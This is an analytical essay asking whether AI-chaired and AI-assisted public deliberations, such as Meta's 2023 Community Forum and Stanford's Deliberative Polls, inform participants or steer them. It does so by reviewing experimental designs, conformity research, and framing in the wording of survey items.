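# Does AI-assisted public deliberation inform participants or steer their views?

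## What AI-assisted deliberation is and what would count as steering it

Public deliberation is structured discussion in which people hear information and each other's reasons on a public question before giving a view. Governments have convened these discussions for decades, on matters such as climate policy and constitutional reform. AI companies now convene them too, to ask how their products should behave. Software increasingly briefs participants, chairs sessions and writes up conclusions, which human staff used to do.

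A forum that Meta held in October 2023 is a typical case. Over one weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met in small video groups to discuss 38 proposals about AI chatbots. Software chaired the groups by managing the queue of speakers, nudging people who had not spoken, intervening against incivility and moving each group through the agenda. Under one proposal, chatbots would use a person's past conversations "to offer the best user experience", provided that the user knows about it and can see and delete the history. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that support for this proposal rose from 67.3% to 78.0% among the Americans and from 74.6% to 87.8% among the Spaniards. Meta had announced in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) that the forum would inform its product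 and policy decisions. The company writes in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, that the findings informed its strategy on chatbot memory.

A comparison group of 1,108 people answered the same two surveys without deliberating. On a scale from 0 to 10, the American participants moved 0.51 points further towards the proposal than their comparison group, the Brazilians 0.57 and the Spaniards 0.99. The German difference, 0.33, was too small to distinguish from chance. The weekend therefore probably contributed to the rise in support in three of the four countries, but these results don't show which part of it changed opinions. Participants received a briefing, put questions to experts, listened to strangers, followed an automated agenda and presumably knew whose forum it was. A participant might have moved towards the proposal because the right to delete her history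 answered her worry about privacy, or because she noticed that everyone else in the group had already done so.

### The formats, and why their defenders want people to change their minds

Meta's forum was a kind of mini-public, which is a small group that deliberates on a public question and is usually chosen by lot to resemble the population. The best-known format is the citizens' assembly, which Česnulaitytė, writing for the OECD, traces to Canada. Its members typically meet over several weekends, hear experts and advocates, and vote on written recommendations. The OECD's examples include the Irish assembly whose work on abortion led to a referendum and the French climate convention of 2019–2020, which influenced the country's Climate Act. The OECD's database of such processes holds more than 600 cases, according to People Powered's *OECD deliberative democracy database* (2023).

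Meta used a different format, the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, a random sample answers a survey, receives balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups and puts questions to competing experts. The same people then answer the survey again, confidentially and without having to reach agreement. Meta's forum only approximated a random sample because it recruited from the opt-in panels of the polling firm YouGov. Of 4,082 Americans interviewed, 1,357 expressed interest and 393 took part.

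The two formats are open to different kinds of pressure. An assembly has to agree on a common text, so a determined minority or a tired majority can push holdouts to agree. A Deliberative Poll does not require agreement, but participants can only move between answers that the organisers wrote in advance.

Defenders of both formats expect and want some opinions to shift. They start from what social scientists call rational ignorance, the idea that most people have little reason to study a policy question because one vote among millions changes nothing. An ordinary poll then collects what the Stanford lab calls "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines". A Deliberative Poll is meant to show what the same public would think if it had time, information and other people to discuss the question with. If that is the aim, a large change between the two surveys indicates how far the first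 answers were from considered ones.

The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects that if participants change their minds, many people who did not take part will disagree with the result, and she asks why they should accept it. Fishkin's team answers in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) that the sample stands in for those who were absent, and that the result represents what the whole public would think under good conditions. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the legitimacy of the result depend on why participants changed their minds. Someone who was absent may have grounds to accept what people like her concluded after weighing the arguments, but she has no such grounds if they were following the chair.

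### Why organisers bring in AI, and the jobs it does

The main argument for AI comes from a problem that Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. Political equality, in which every voice counts the same, conflicts with mass participation and deliberation, and each of those conflicts with the other. Familiar institutions manage two of the three at a time, as *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) shows with three examples. A national vote achieves equality and participation, but most voters have not thought hard about the question. Online forums may combine discussion with large numbers, but then the loudest or best-organised people dominate. A Deliberative Poll gives a few hundred people an equal and thoughtful hearing but leaves out everyone else.

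The obstacle to including everyone else is largely practical. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a "Deliberation Day", when the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. That would require an enormous number of trained human facilitators. Software that chairs a group of ten can in principle chair any number of such groups at once. Fishkin's team and Tessler's group at Google DeepMind are interested in automation for this reason, and both build the systems they write about.

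AI systems now do five jobs in deliberation, and the jobs fall roughly in the order of the event.

1. Supplying information. A system compiles or explains the material that participants read, or answers their questions of fact.
2. Talking with participants one to one. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals, including proposals from Meta's forum, with one of six widely used chatbots. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.
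3. Running the discussion. The Stanford platform gives each speaker 45 seconds at a time and keeps the group to the agenda. Its developers call it "AI-assisted" because it polls the group on such matters as whether a proposal has had enough discussion, and leaves the decision to the members. In November 2025 the platform hosted 503 people from the United States and India for a forum on AI agents backed by Microsoft, Meta and four other companies, as described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*.
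4. Drafting and summarising. A system condenses what people said, or writes a group statement that members can jointly endorse, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does.
5. Combining views. Pol.is, an online consultation tool, sorts participants into clusters by how they vote on each other's statements and shows where the clusters agree. Some researchers go further and have a model predict how each person would judge an option.

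The jobs early in the list can change what participants think, while drafting and combining, which come later, can change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion.

### Persuasion, conformity, demand effects, framing and steering

Suppose that a participant in Meta's forum arrives opposed to chatbot memory and leaves having ticked "favour". Several quite different things may have happened.

In persuasion, a person changes her view because she accepts a reason or a piece of information. For example, she learns that users could delete their history, decides that this meets her objection, and changes her answer.

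Participants conform when they change their answer because of what others in the group appear to think, without accepting the others' reasons. For example, a participant may still find the privacy risk of a proposal too high, but say she supports it because seven people have spoken in favour and she does not want to be the awkward one.

In a demand effect, a participant changes her answer because she guesses what the organisers want or expect. This can happen even if nobody in her group says anything. For example, she might assume that a company that makes chatbots would like them to remember things, and say she agrees out of politeness.

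A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question, option or briefing is worded or selected, when the substance stays the same. The forum tested three versions of the memory proposal. After deliberation, support among American participants ranged from 34.0% for the version in which the chatbot uses past conversations even if the user is not informed to 78.0% for the version with notice and deletion. That gap is not a framing effect, because the versions give users different rights. But all three contain the phrase "to offer the best user experience", which mentions a benefit and no drawback. If support dropped when the same practice was described as "keeping and reusing what users have typed", that drop would be a framing effect.

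Steering is the broadest of these terms. It is any effect of the process on the outcome, intended or not, that does not work through reasons participants could examine and accept. For example, if a platform always took the arguments for a proposal first and moved on when the conversation slowed, most groups would spend much longer on the case for the proposal than on the case against it. Conformity, demand effects and framing effects all count as steering when they change the outcome.

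On the imaginary platform, each member of the group may have accepted a good argument, but none of them could examine the timing rule that kept the other arguments short. Persuasion by good arguments therefore doesn't rule out steering, because people can reason well about everything they hear and still be led to a conclusion by how it was selected. A group can also be steered to a conclusion that is true, or that its members would have reached anyway with a fuller hearing.

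### When other people's opinions count as evidence

Some cases of influence are hard to classify as either persuasion or conformity. In social psychology, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) distinguishes two reasons for following others. Normative influence is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", for instance to avoid ridicule. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality".

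They tested the distinction on 101 students with a task borrowed from Solomon Asch, in which students had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but on two thirds of the trials the other participants all gave the same wrong answer. When the others were accomplices sitting in the same room, students joined them in an average of 7.08 errors over two series of 18 judgments. In a second condition, each student sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button and saw the supposed answers of the others as lights on a panel. The average fell only to 5.92 errors. In Asch's experiment, subjects who judged alone had averaged less than one error.

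Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people who have little to fear from the group still treat its judgment as information. The conformity that remained in their experiment may not have been purely informational, since many of the students had not understood that their answers were anonymous. Still, the finding is directly relevant to the Deliberative Poll, whose main protection against conformity is a confidential questionnaire. Confidentiality weakens the wish to please others but does not address the belief that they are probably right.

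In another condition, Deutsch and Gerard kept the partitions and buttons but told the students that they formed a team, and that the five most accurate of the twenty teams would win theatre tickets. Errors more than doubled, to 12.47, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the fifteen students mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others. When students instead wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, errors dropped sharply, in most versions to fewer than three. The sizes of these effects will not carry over to a citizens' forum, because policies have no correct answer in the way that line lengths do, but the mechanisms may well carry over.

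Suppose a participant sees that eight of the ten people in her group favour the proposal after two hours of talk. They seem sensible, and she thinks they have probably seen something she missed, so she changes her answer and means it. Strictly, this is sincere conformity rather than persuasion. She has accepted the majority's view as information but has accepted none of their reasons, and she could not explain to Lafont's absent citizen why the proposal is a good one. The usual checks will miss this. A secret ballot will not reveal it, because she believes her new answer. Nor will a follow-up survey months later, because informational influence, as BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming* notes, normally produces real and lasting changes of belief.

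Whether her deference is sensible depends on how the eight came to agree. Their agreement is some evidence that they are right if they reached their views separately, but much weaker evidence if they read the same briefing, sat through the same session and followed the first confident speaker. The total also counts her answer as a ninth judgment in favour, which can mislead readers because she deferred to the other eight.

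Deutsch and Gerard noted that "a measuring or computing machine" can influence people in much the same way, though people probably don't influence the machine in return. Their example was an instrument that people had learned from experience to consider infallible. A participant who adopts a chatbot's answer because such systems are usually right is in the same position as the woman who trusted the eight, but has less opportunity to ask how the answer was reached.

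### Why a change of mind does not settle the question, and neither does its absence

The rise from 67.3% to 78.0% therefore cannot, taken alone, count for or against Meta's forum, because all of the routes above lead to the same survey answer. Hewitt and colleagues use Deliberative Polls as their standard for judging chatbots because, they argue, participants change their minds "primarily by recognizing reasons they endorse". They call this plausible, and it may be true, but it needs checking, because if a poll had steered its participants, a chatbot that pushed people the same way would pass the test. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that similar shifts in opinion do not show similar mechanisms.

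The direction in which opinions move can help show whether the software steered them. In Meta's forum, German participants moved against the idea that chatbots should be human-like, from an average of 5.20 to 4.77, while Spanish participants moved towards it, from 4.80 to 5.57. A single push built into the software could hardly have produced both shifts, but differences in translation, in the experts' answers or in how discussion developed in each country could have.

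Stable opinions are just as ambiguous. Chang and colleagues ask readers to treat the views that did not shift as considered judgments too, since participants kept them after hearing the counter-arguments. That is fair if the counter-arguments got a proper hearing, but if the briefing left out the strongest one, the omission may be why opinions did not change. An average can also stay the same while people move in opposite directions, some persuaded and others merely conforming.

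Whether a deliberation steers its participants does not depend on the organisers' motives. In 2021, Fishkin's team ran a Deliberative Poll on climate and energy with 962 participants, moderated by an automated platform. They state that the aim "was not to persuade the participants to move in any particular direction", and they supplied balanced briefings and panels. Opinion shifted significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more against climate change. The likeliest explanation may be that the evidence on climate favours one side, so a fair hearing moves people towards it. The participants who began most sceptical also came to agree more with factual statements about climate change, which fits that explanation but would fit equally well if they had picked up which answers the event seemed to favour. The organisers' good faith is not enough to show which explanation is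 right, because a lopsided choice of proposals or experts has the same effect whether or not it was deliberate.

The six chatbots in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues had no instructions to persuade anyone, but about 44% of the people who discussed policy with them said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. To find out whether such changes came from reasons, organisers have to vary the process, for example by giving randomly chosen groups a different briefing, facilitator or wording, and see whether the outcome changes too.

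## Measuring how much deliberation changes opinions

To measure how much a deliberation changed people's opinions, organisers need to estimate what the same people would have said without it. Their answers to a survey beforehand are a poor estimate, because weeks may pass before the second survey, people follow the news during that time, and answering the first survey may itself make them think about the topic. Organisers therefore need a comparison group of similar people who skip the deliberation and answer the same questions at the same two times.

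In the most informative design, organisers survey everyone and then randomly assign each person to deliberate, to receive only the briefing, or to receive nothing. Afterwards, they survey everyone again in the same way. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to spend a weekend on energy policy probably differ from people who stay at home, and may be more willing to change their minds. For the same reason, analysts should count people in their assigned group even if they never turned up.

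Suppose a city asks residents whether its housing office should use an AI system to sort applications, and their support changes as follows.

| Group | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing and discussion | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| Briefing only | 40% | 46% | 6 |
| Neither | 41% | 43% | 2 |

The 2-point change in the last row would have happened without the deliberation, so the total effect of the deliberation is 15 − 2 = 13 points. Information accounts for 6 − 2 = 4 of those points and discussion for the other 15 − 6 = 9. A city that surveyed only the deliberators would have reported a 15-point change and could not have separated the effects of information and discussion from the change that would have happened anyway.

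The figure of 9 is the effect of discussion on people who already have the briefing. Discussion without a briefing might have a larger or smaller effect. The figure also includes the effect of anything else that only the first group received, such as a session with experts or a second look at the briefing.

### Counting groups as well as people

Members of a discussion group influence each other, so their answers are not independent. If one persuasive speaker wins over a table of ten, an analyst who counts ten separate changes of mind will be too confident in the result. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of participants by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of the groups and *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them. With 400 deliberators in groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the sample provides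 about as much information as 210 people who never met. Ordinary survey software leaves this correction out unless the analyst asks for it.

### Net and gross change

The average shift in opinion can hide many individual changes. If 30 people out of 100 move towards a proposal, 25 move away from it and 45 stay put, the net change is 5 and the gross change is 55. Net change measures the effect of deliberation on the overall result, but gross change bears more directly on steering because it counts everyone who reconsidered. A group in which 30 people were persuaded to support the proposal and 25 gave in to neighbours who opposed it has the same net change as one in which only 5 people moved, all towards the proposal.

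Gross change also needs a comparison group, perhaps more than net change does. People who choose 6 on a ten-point scale in March often choose 7 in April for no particular reason. Suppose 55 deliberators change their answers, while in a comparison group of the same size 20 people move up and 18 move down. The comparison group's gross change is 38 without any deliberation, so the deliberators made only 17 more changes than people who didn't deliberate.

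Published results mostly concern net change. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) summarises, in a footnote, 50 indices of policy opinion from seven Deliberative Polls. The average net shift, ignoring direction, was 0.092, or about 9% of the scale if the indices run from 0 to 1, as they appear to. Of the 50 shifts, 34 were statistically significant. The paper's footnotes also report a correlation of −0.61 between how much participants in a poll knew beforehand and how far their opinions moved. If that pattern holds, participants' views in forums on AI behaviour should shift a lot and be easier to steer, because few participants will have thought much about questions such as whether a chatbot should remember them.

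### The Tanzanian experiment

The fullest use of the three-group design was in Tanzania, which discovered offshore natural gas in 2010, with reserves then valued at about fifteen times the country's annual output. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) report asking a national sample of 2,001 adults how to use the gas money. In early 2015, the team interviewed ten people in each of 200 villages and urban blocks. In 100 of those places, chosen at random, seven of the ten watched a half-hour video on the arguments for and against various gas policies. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders and politicians from the three main parties had contributed to the script and approved it.

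Of the 702 people who saw the video, 401 were chosen by lot for a Deliberative Poll in Dar es Salaam that April, and 370 came. Over two days they discussed four questions in 25 small groups and questioned panels of experts after each discussion. Some weeks later, interviewers telephoned all three groups in the study and reached 93% of the original sample.

For each topic, the team combined several survey questions into an index and estimated the following equation:

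follow-up answer = constant + *b*₁ × first answer + *b*₂ × invited to deliberate + *b*₃ × video only + *b*₄ × untreated neighbour + error

Here *b*₂ corresponds to the 13 points in the invented example, *b*₃ to the 4 points, and *b*₂ − *b*₃ to the 9 points. The fourth term covers people who received nothing but lived near participants, in case opinions spread through the village. The survey detected no such spread. The main estimates, in standard deviations, were:

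| Outcome | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Sell gas abroad rather than use it for cheap energy | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Save the revenue rather than spend it | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Pay cash directly to citizens | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Spend on social services rather than infrastructure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Transparency and independent oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge of the gas discovery | 0.13 | 0.33 |

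An effect of 0.29 standard deviations would move someone from the median to about the 39th percentile of support for cash payments, a moderate change that could turn a narrow majority into a minority. The statistical evidence is strong for the effects on selling gas, cash payments and social services, but weaker for the effect on transparency. The text accompanying the results gives the effect on social services as about 0.3, but the table of estimates gives 0.129. The video alone had no detectable effect on any of the five policy topics.

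The people who got nothing were essential to the comparison because their opinions changed too. The supplement to the published version, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2022), in *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse*, gives average answers to each question for all three groups. On whether to save the money or spend it now, the people invited to deliberate moved towards spending by 15% of the length of the scale, and the untreated group moved by 14%. On selling gas rather than using it for cheap electricity, the invited group moved by 21% of the scale and the untreated group by 9%, so almost half of the apparent change would have happened anyway. The share of untreated people who knew where the gas was also rose, from about 48% to 67%. News coverage may explain some of this, as may the switch from home to phone interviews. Whatever the cause, it affected all three groups, so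 subtracting the untreated group's change removes it.

Two weaknesses of the analysis seem minor. People invited to deliberate were about three percentage points more likely to answer the follow-up survey, but the effect on cash payments stays between −0.21 and −0.34 under pessimistic and optimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out. The team also adjusted its main estimates for similarity among people from the same village, but not among people from the same discussion group. This probably made little difference, because later opinions differed between discussion groups no more than chance would predict.

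### What the extra change came from

In Tanzania, the two-day event changed opinions, but the video alone did not. Sandefur and colleagues do not think this was because the event's participants learned more, and describe the two groups' knowledge gains as "statistically indistinguishable". If that is right, greater knowledge is unlikely to explain the change in opinions.

Their own estimates make this hard to accept. Knowledge rose by 0.33 standard deviations among those invited to deliberate and by 0.13 among those who only saw the video. The gap of 0.20 is about two and a half times its standard error on a rough calculation. *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2018), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found an even wider gap, 0.47 against 0.14. It also mentions that the deliberators watched the video a second time before their discussions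 began. So the group that changed its mind had received the information twice, questioned experts about it and learned more.

Extra learning of this kind may still be a poor explanation. The quiz covered where the gas was, who was president when prospectors found it and how the revenue compared with the cost of a hospital. Knowing these facts seems unlikely to turn someone against cash payments. But the quiz did not test whether people understood the policy arguments, and the two groups may have differed there by much more than 0.20. It also would not have measured what people learned from an expert's answer about how cash payments had worked elsewhere.

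On the favourable reading, the extra change came from reasoning. Birdsall and colleagues write that discussion "allows people to see the implications of what they are learning". A farmer might hear in the video that the government could share the revenue out as cash and like the idea, until someone in her group asks who would then pay for the clinic. The video contained the facts she needed, but she had not connected them. The results give this reading some support. Economists have traditionally advised countries with new resource wealth to save much of it, and a separate sample of Tanzanian officials, academics and other professionals divided about evenly between saving and spending. The participants strongly favoured spending and did not change their view. People who were deferring to educated opinion would probably have shifted on that question too.

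The less favourable reading is that the event itself changed people's views, for reasons that had little to do with the arguments. The organisers brought farmers and traders from across the country to the capital for two days, seated them in front of well-known experts and had university graduates lead their discussions. Some participants may have concluded that informed people oppose cash payments and adopted that view on trust. Others may have followed their group. *Deliberative Distortions?* places deliberation at the high end of a continuum and most everyday discussion near the bottom, so participants could have talked without weighing arguments.

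Sandefur and colleagues tested whether facilitators or fellow group members influenced participants' opinions, and found no evidence that either did. But those tests compare discussion groups with each other, so they cannot detect an influence that all 25 groups shared. All participants saw the same video and attended the same event, with the same expert panels. If the experts' answers were biased against cash payments, any resulting change in opinion would be counted as an effect of deliberation.

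The favourable reading seems somewhat more likely, mainly because of the result on saving. But the experiment cannot show which reading is correct, because it had no groups that only heard the experts or only discussed the issues.

### Separating the parts in New Haven

An older experiment, reported by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, came closer to separating the effects of the event's parts while still giving everyone the full programme. In March 2002, 132 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend discussing whether to expand the regional airport and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. The researchers randomly divided them into 16 small groups. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Everyone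 completed the questionnaire by telephone at recruitment, on paper after the first session and again at the end.

The most important survey is the one after the first session. By then, everybody had accepted the invitation, received briefings on both issues and had time to talk them over with family and friends. The two halves differed only in which issue they had just discussed, so each served as the comparison group for the other.

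The half that had discussed revenue sharing moved by 0.313 on that issue (on a scale from −1 to 1), away from local control and towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. The half that had discussed the airport moved by 0.012 in the other direction on the same issue. Once this second half had discussed revenue sharing too, it moved by 0.318. The sessions apparently caused nearly all of the change in this opinion, and the briefing and anticipation of the sessions caused almost none.

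On the airport, by contrast, the half that had discussed it moved 0.168 away from expansion and the other half moved 0.085 in the same direction, a difference that could easily be chance. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people already had settled views about the airport, which the main local newspaper had covered in 74 articles over the previous year, compared with seven that mentioned revenue sharing. They think most of the change came from reading and conversation before the weekend.

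Everyone in the comparison had agreed to come, so it rules out the explanation that volunteers are more changeable than other people. It also rules out a general wish to please the organisers, which would have affected both halves alike. It does not rule out a more specific demand effect, in which participants learn during a session which answer seems to be approved. It also cannot separate the effect of talk among citizens from the influence of experts, because each session included both.

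Learning is also a more plausible explanation here than in Tanzania. Among participants who discussed revenue sharing first, the average share of correct answers to questions on that topic rose from 24% to 64% by the end of the session, compared with a rise from 27% to 34% in the other half. Opinions and knowledge therefore changed together in the same people, although the quiz had only two questions specific to each topic. This pattern would be expected if learning facts changed people's minds, but also if a lively session improved their memory for facts and separately led them to adopt the view of their table.

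The results call for some caution because the experiment had few groups. The trial's public registry entry, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* (Farrar 2016), lists individuals as the unit of randomisation and records no clusters, although the lot assigned whole groups to one order or the other. The main finding would probably remain significant after a correction for clustering. The gap between the halves on revenue sharing is about 4.2 standard errors, and it would fall to about 3.2 with groups of eight and a within-group correlation (*ρ*) of 0.1. The experiment's smaller effects are less likely to remain significant.

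### America in One Room

The best-known recent Deliberative Polls in the United States are called America in One Room. They were much larger than the New Haven weekend, but their comparison groups are less informative. In the first, in 2019, more than 500 registered voters met in person to discuss five national issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) found that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on questions that had sharply divided them. In the second, the automated climate and energy poll of 2021, participants met in 104 small groups.

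The climate poll's comparison group of 661 people makes it possible to tell how much of the shift towards climate action the event caused. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* focuses on the 27 questions that most divided the parties, and on 22 of these the deliberators moved significantly more than the comparison group. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more favourable to a new generation of nuclear power plants, and most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas, so the movement was not entirely one way.

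Fishkin's team counts a narrower gap between the parties' average positions as depolarisation, whether one party moved or both did. By that definition the poll clearly reduced polarisation, but the measure does little to explain why. On most of these questions Democrats began near one end of the scale and had little room to move further. Any influence that pushed everyone towards climate action, whether a good argument or a slanted briefing, would have moved Republicans more and narrowed the gap.

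The comparison group does rule out some explanations, such as climate news in August and September 2021. That news reached both samples, but the people who only answered surveys hardly changed their opinions. Among them, those who gave extreme answers in the first survey tended to give slightly milder ones in the second, because extreme answers are partly due to chance. Without the comparison group, an analyst could have mistaken this shift for depolarisation.

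However, the polling organisation drew the comparison group as a separate sample from the same panel, rather than recruiting one set of willing participants and dividing them at random. The people who deliberated had agreed to spend time discussing climate policy, while the others had agreed only to answer questions. Weighting can make the two samples alike in age, party and education, but not in openness to persuasion. The poll also had no group that received only the briefing and none with a human facilitator. It therefore measures only a total effect, like the 13 points in the invented example, and not how much of that effect came from the briefing, the experts, the other participants or the software. Meta's forum has the same limitation.

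### The results a year later

Researchers surveyed participants in both polls again about a year later. For the first poll, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that deliberators differed significantly from the comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. For the climate poll, the team surveyed both samples in October 2022, shortly before the congressional midterms.

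The published follow-up on climate mostly concerns voting, and does not show whether the Republicans who had shifted towards supporting climate action in 2021 still supported it. Taking part had no strong effect by itself on whether people wanted Democrats to control Congress. But that preference was more closely tied to the importance people attached to climate change among deliberators than in the comparison group. Deliberators who called climate the most important issue were about 10% more likely to favour Democratic control than people in the comparison group who said the same, while those who thought it unimportant were 23% less likely to do so than their counterparts. The team found no such difference when it ran the same analysis with crime, which nobody had discussed.

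Fishkin's team concludes that the event created more "deliberative voters", people who connect their views on an issue with their vote. That may be true, but the team sorted people by how important they considered climate change a year after the event, and the event may have changed who ended up in each category. Random sampling does not fix this problem. A participant who still considers climate change unimportant after a weekend discussing it is probably a firm sceptic, whereas someone in the comparison group who gives the same answer may never have thought about it. The participant would therefore be less likely to want a Democratic Congress even if the deliberation had not changed any votes.

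## Checking the question, the options and the briefing for framing

A comparison group can show how far a deliberation moved opinions, but it cannot reveal slanted questions, because both groups answer the same ones. Suppose a question's wording adds ten points to support in both groups and in both surveys. The estimated effect is still correct, because the ten points cancel when an analyst subtracts one group's change from the other's. But the reported level of support is ten points too high, and a company deciding whether to adopt a rule will probably look at that level.

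### Choices organisers make before anyone speaks

Organisers decide what to ask, which answers to offer, what to put in the briefing and whom to invite as experts. Each choice can change the result without anybody making a false statement.

Meta's forum asked what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. The results Chang and colleagues published cover twelve topics, including memory, offensive language and romance, but not advertising or the use of conversations to train new models. A participant might object to chatbot memory mainly because a company could profit from what she told it in confidence. She could say so in her group, but no proposal dealt with her objection, so the results could not show how many people shared it.

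The list of options also affects what people see as moderate. Of the forum's three versions of chatbot memory, the one with notice and deletion is the strictest, so it looks like the cautious choice. If the list had instead run from chatbots that remember nothing up to this version, the same proposal would have been the most permissive. Participants could oppose all three versions, but someone looking for a middle position might well have chosen differently from the other list.

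An advisory committee vetted the forum's briefing and also supplied many of the forum's experts. The experts were therefore a weaker safeguard than independently chosen ones would have been, because an argument the committee overlooked could easily be missing from both the briefing and what the experts said. The knowledge quiz could not reveal such a gap either. The briefing contained the answers to all five questions, so higher scores show only that people took in the briefing.

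In some exercises participants write their own statements and vote on each other's. Organisers usually supply a few examples to start with, as Anthropic did in Collective Constitutional AI, which asked members of the public to propose rules for a chatbot. If all the examples are about things a chatbot should refuse to do, participants will probably propose more rules of that kind, and fewer will think to propose that it refuse less.

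### Two properties in one item

Hewitt and colleagues reprint the English wording of the forum's survey items in the supplement to their chatbot experiment. One item was "AI Chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default." After deliberation, 67.1% of the American participants agreed with it, up from 62.8%.

The item joins two properties that people may well want separately. A user might like a chatbot that behaves the same way every time but speaks bluntly, and another might enjoy surprises as long as they are never cruel. Neither has an accurate answer to give. Two items would solve the problem:

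- AI chatbots should be predictable by default.
- AI chatbots should avoid giving offence by default.

The original item can give the same result in two towns with different views on avoiding offence. For example, 70 people might agree with it in each of two towns of 100. In the first town, 70 people want both predictability and avoidance of offence, and 30 want neither. In the second, 40 want both, 50 want only predictability and 10 want neither, and 30 of the 50 agree with the item because predictability matters more to them. Separate items would show 70% support for avoiding offence in the first town and 40% in the second. A company that used the original item to justify a rule against offensive answers would therefore have majority support in only one of the towns.

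Chang and colleagues report the forum's result under the question of whether chatbots may discuss topics that some people find offensive, and call it the most popular proposal in that category. Some of its popularity may have come from people who cared only about predictability. On another item, about whether chatbots should be able to give offensive responses if users are informed, 50.7% of the Americans agreed and 32.2% disagreed. The two results are compatible, since a default is not a ban, but they suggest that opposition to offence was weaker than 67.1% implies. The second item also combines two questions, because it covers responses "in ways, or on topics, that some people might find offensive", which could include both an insult and a polite discussion of blasphemy.

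The German answers to the original item are also easy to misread. Agreement rose from 60.9% to 65.5%, but the average score fell from 6.83 to 6.62. The share answering "don't know" fell from 9.9% to 2.1%, and disagreement rose more than agreement did, from 14.4% to 21.3%. Among Germans who gave an opinion, the share who agreed barely changed, at about 67% both times.

Other items include a drawback or a safeguard in their wording. One asked whether chatbots should draw on perspectives from a user's national organisations "regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalized groups". Only 30.0% of the Germans favoured this after deliberation, while 70.4% favoured a version with an exception for perspectives that conflict with human rights. Chang and colleagues conclude that respect for human rights mattered most to participants, which is plausible. However, 51% of the Germans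 approved a third item, which proposed that chatbots take their information primarily from the user's national organisations and did not mention human rights. The 21-point gap between this item and the "regardless" version suggests that many people think of human rights records only when the question mentions them, although the gap is not a clean measure of framing because information and perspectives are not quite the same. Mentioning human rights records could be a useful reminder or could load the question, and organisers cannot tell how much it matters unless they test the item with and without the mention.

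### The bias towards agreeing

Most of the forum's items asked people how strongly they opposed or supported a statement. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, out of politeness, haste or the assumption that a statement in a survey must be sensible. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence.

The forum's results may show a framing effect. One proposal was that chatbots take their information "primarily" from globally recognised authorities, and another was that they take it "primarily" from the user's national organisations. After deliberation, 77% of the Brazilians approved of the first and 69% of the second, so at least 46% must have approved of both. Some may have reasoned that a national health agency is also a global authority, but others probably just found each proposal reasonable when they read it.

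A better check comes from a question that the forum asked in two formats. It concerned people who use a chatbot to help with their relationships, for example to write messages to a partner. Participants gave their opinion of two separate statements, one allowing this only if the other person knows and one allowing it in secret. They also placed themselves on a scale between the two positions. The American results were:

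| Position and time | Separate statements | Either/or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the other person knows, before | 51.1% | 62.5% |
| Only if the other person knows, after | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| Even in secret, before | 26.3% | 15.8% |
| Even in secret, after | 25.9% | 19.9% |

Before deliberation, secrecy had about ten points more support as a separate statement than it had next to its alternative, which is what a bias towards agreeing would produce. But the either/or scale has no option for people who think nobody should use chatbots this way. Some of them probably chose disclosure as the lesser evil, which would help to explain its higher score. The same people answered in both formats, so this was not a randomised test. In Spain, secrecy had about 16% support in both formats before the event. Still, the 11-point difference between formats in Americans' support for disclosure is about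 as large as the 10.7-point rise in support for chatbot memory that the whole weekend produced.

### Whether discussion cancels framing

Defenders of deliberation reasonably argue that people who discuss an issue will notice what a one-sided description of it leaves out. The political scientists Druckman and Nelson tested this in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The version they read affected the opinions of people who did not discuss the article and of people who discussed it only with others who had read the same version. The effect disappeared in groups that contained readers of both versions. Druckman later found in *Political Preference Formation* (2004) that mixed groups also weaken the effect of choosing between logically equivalent descriptions, such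 as an employment rate and the matching unemployment rate.

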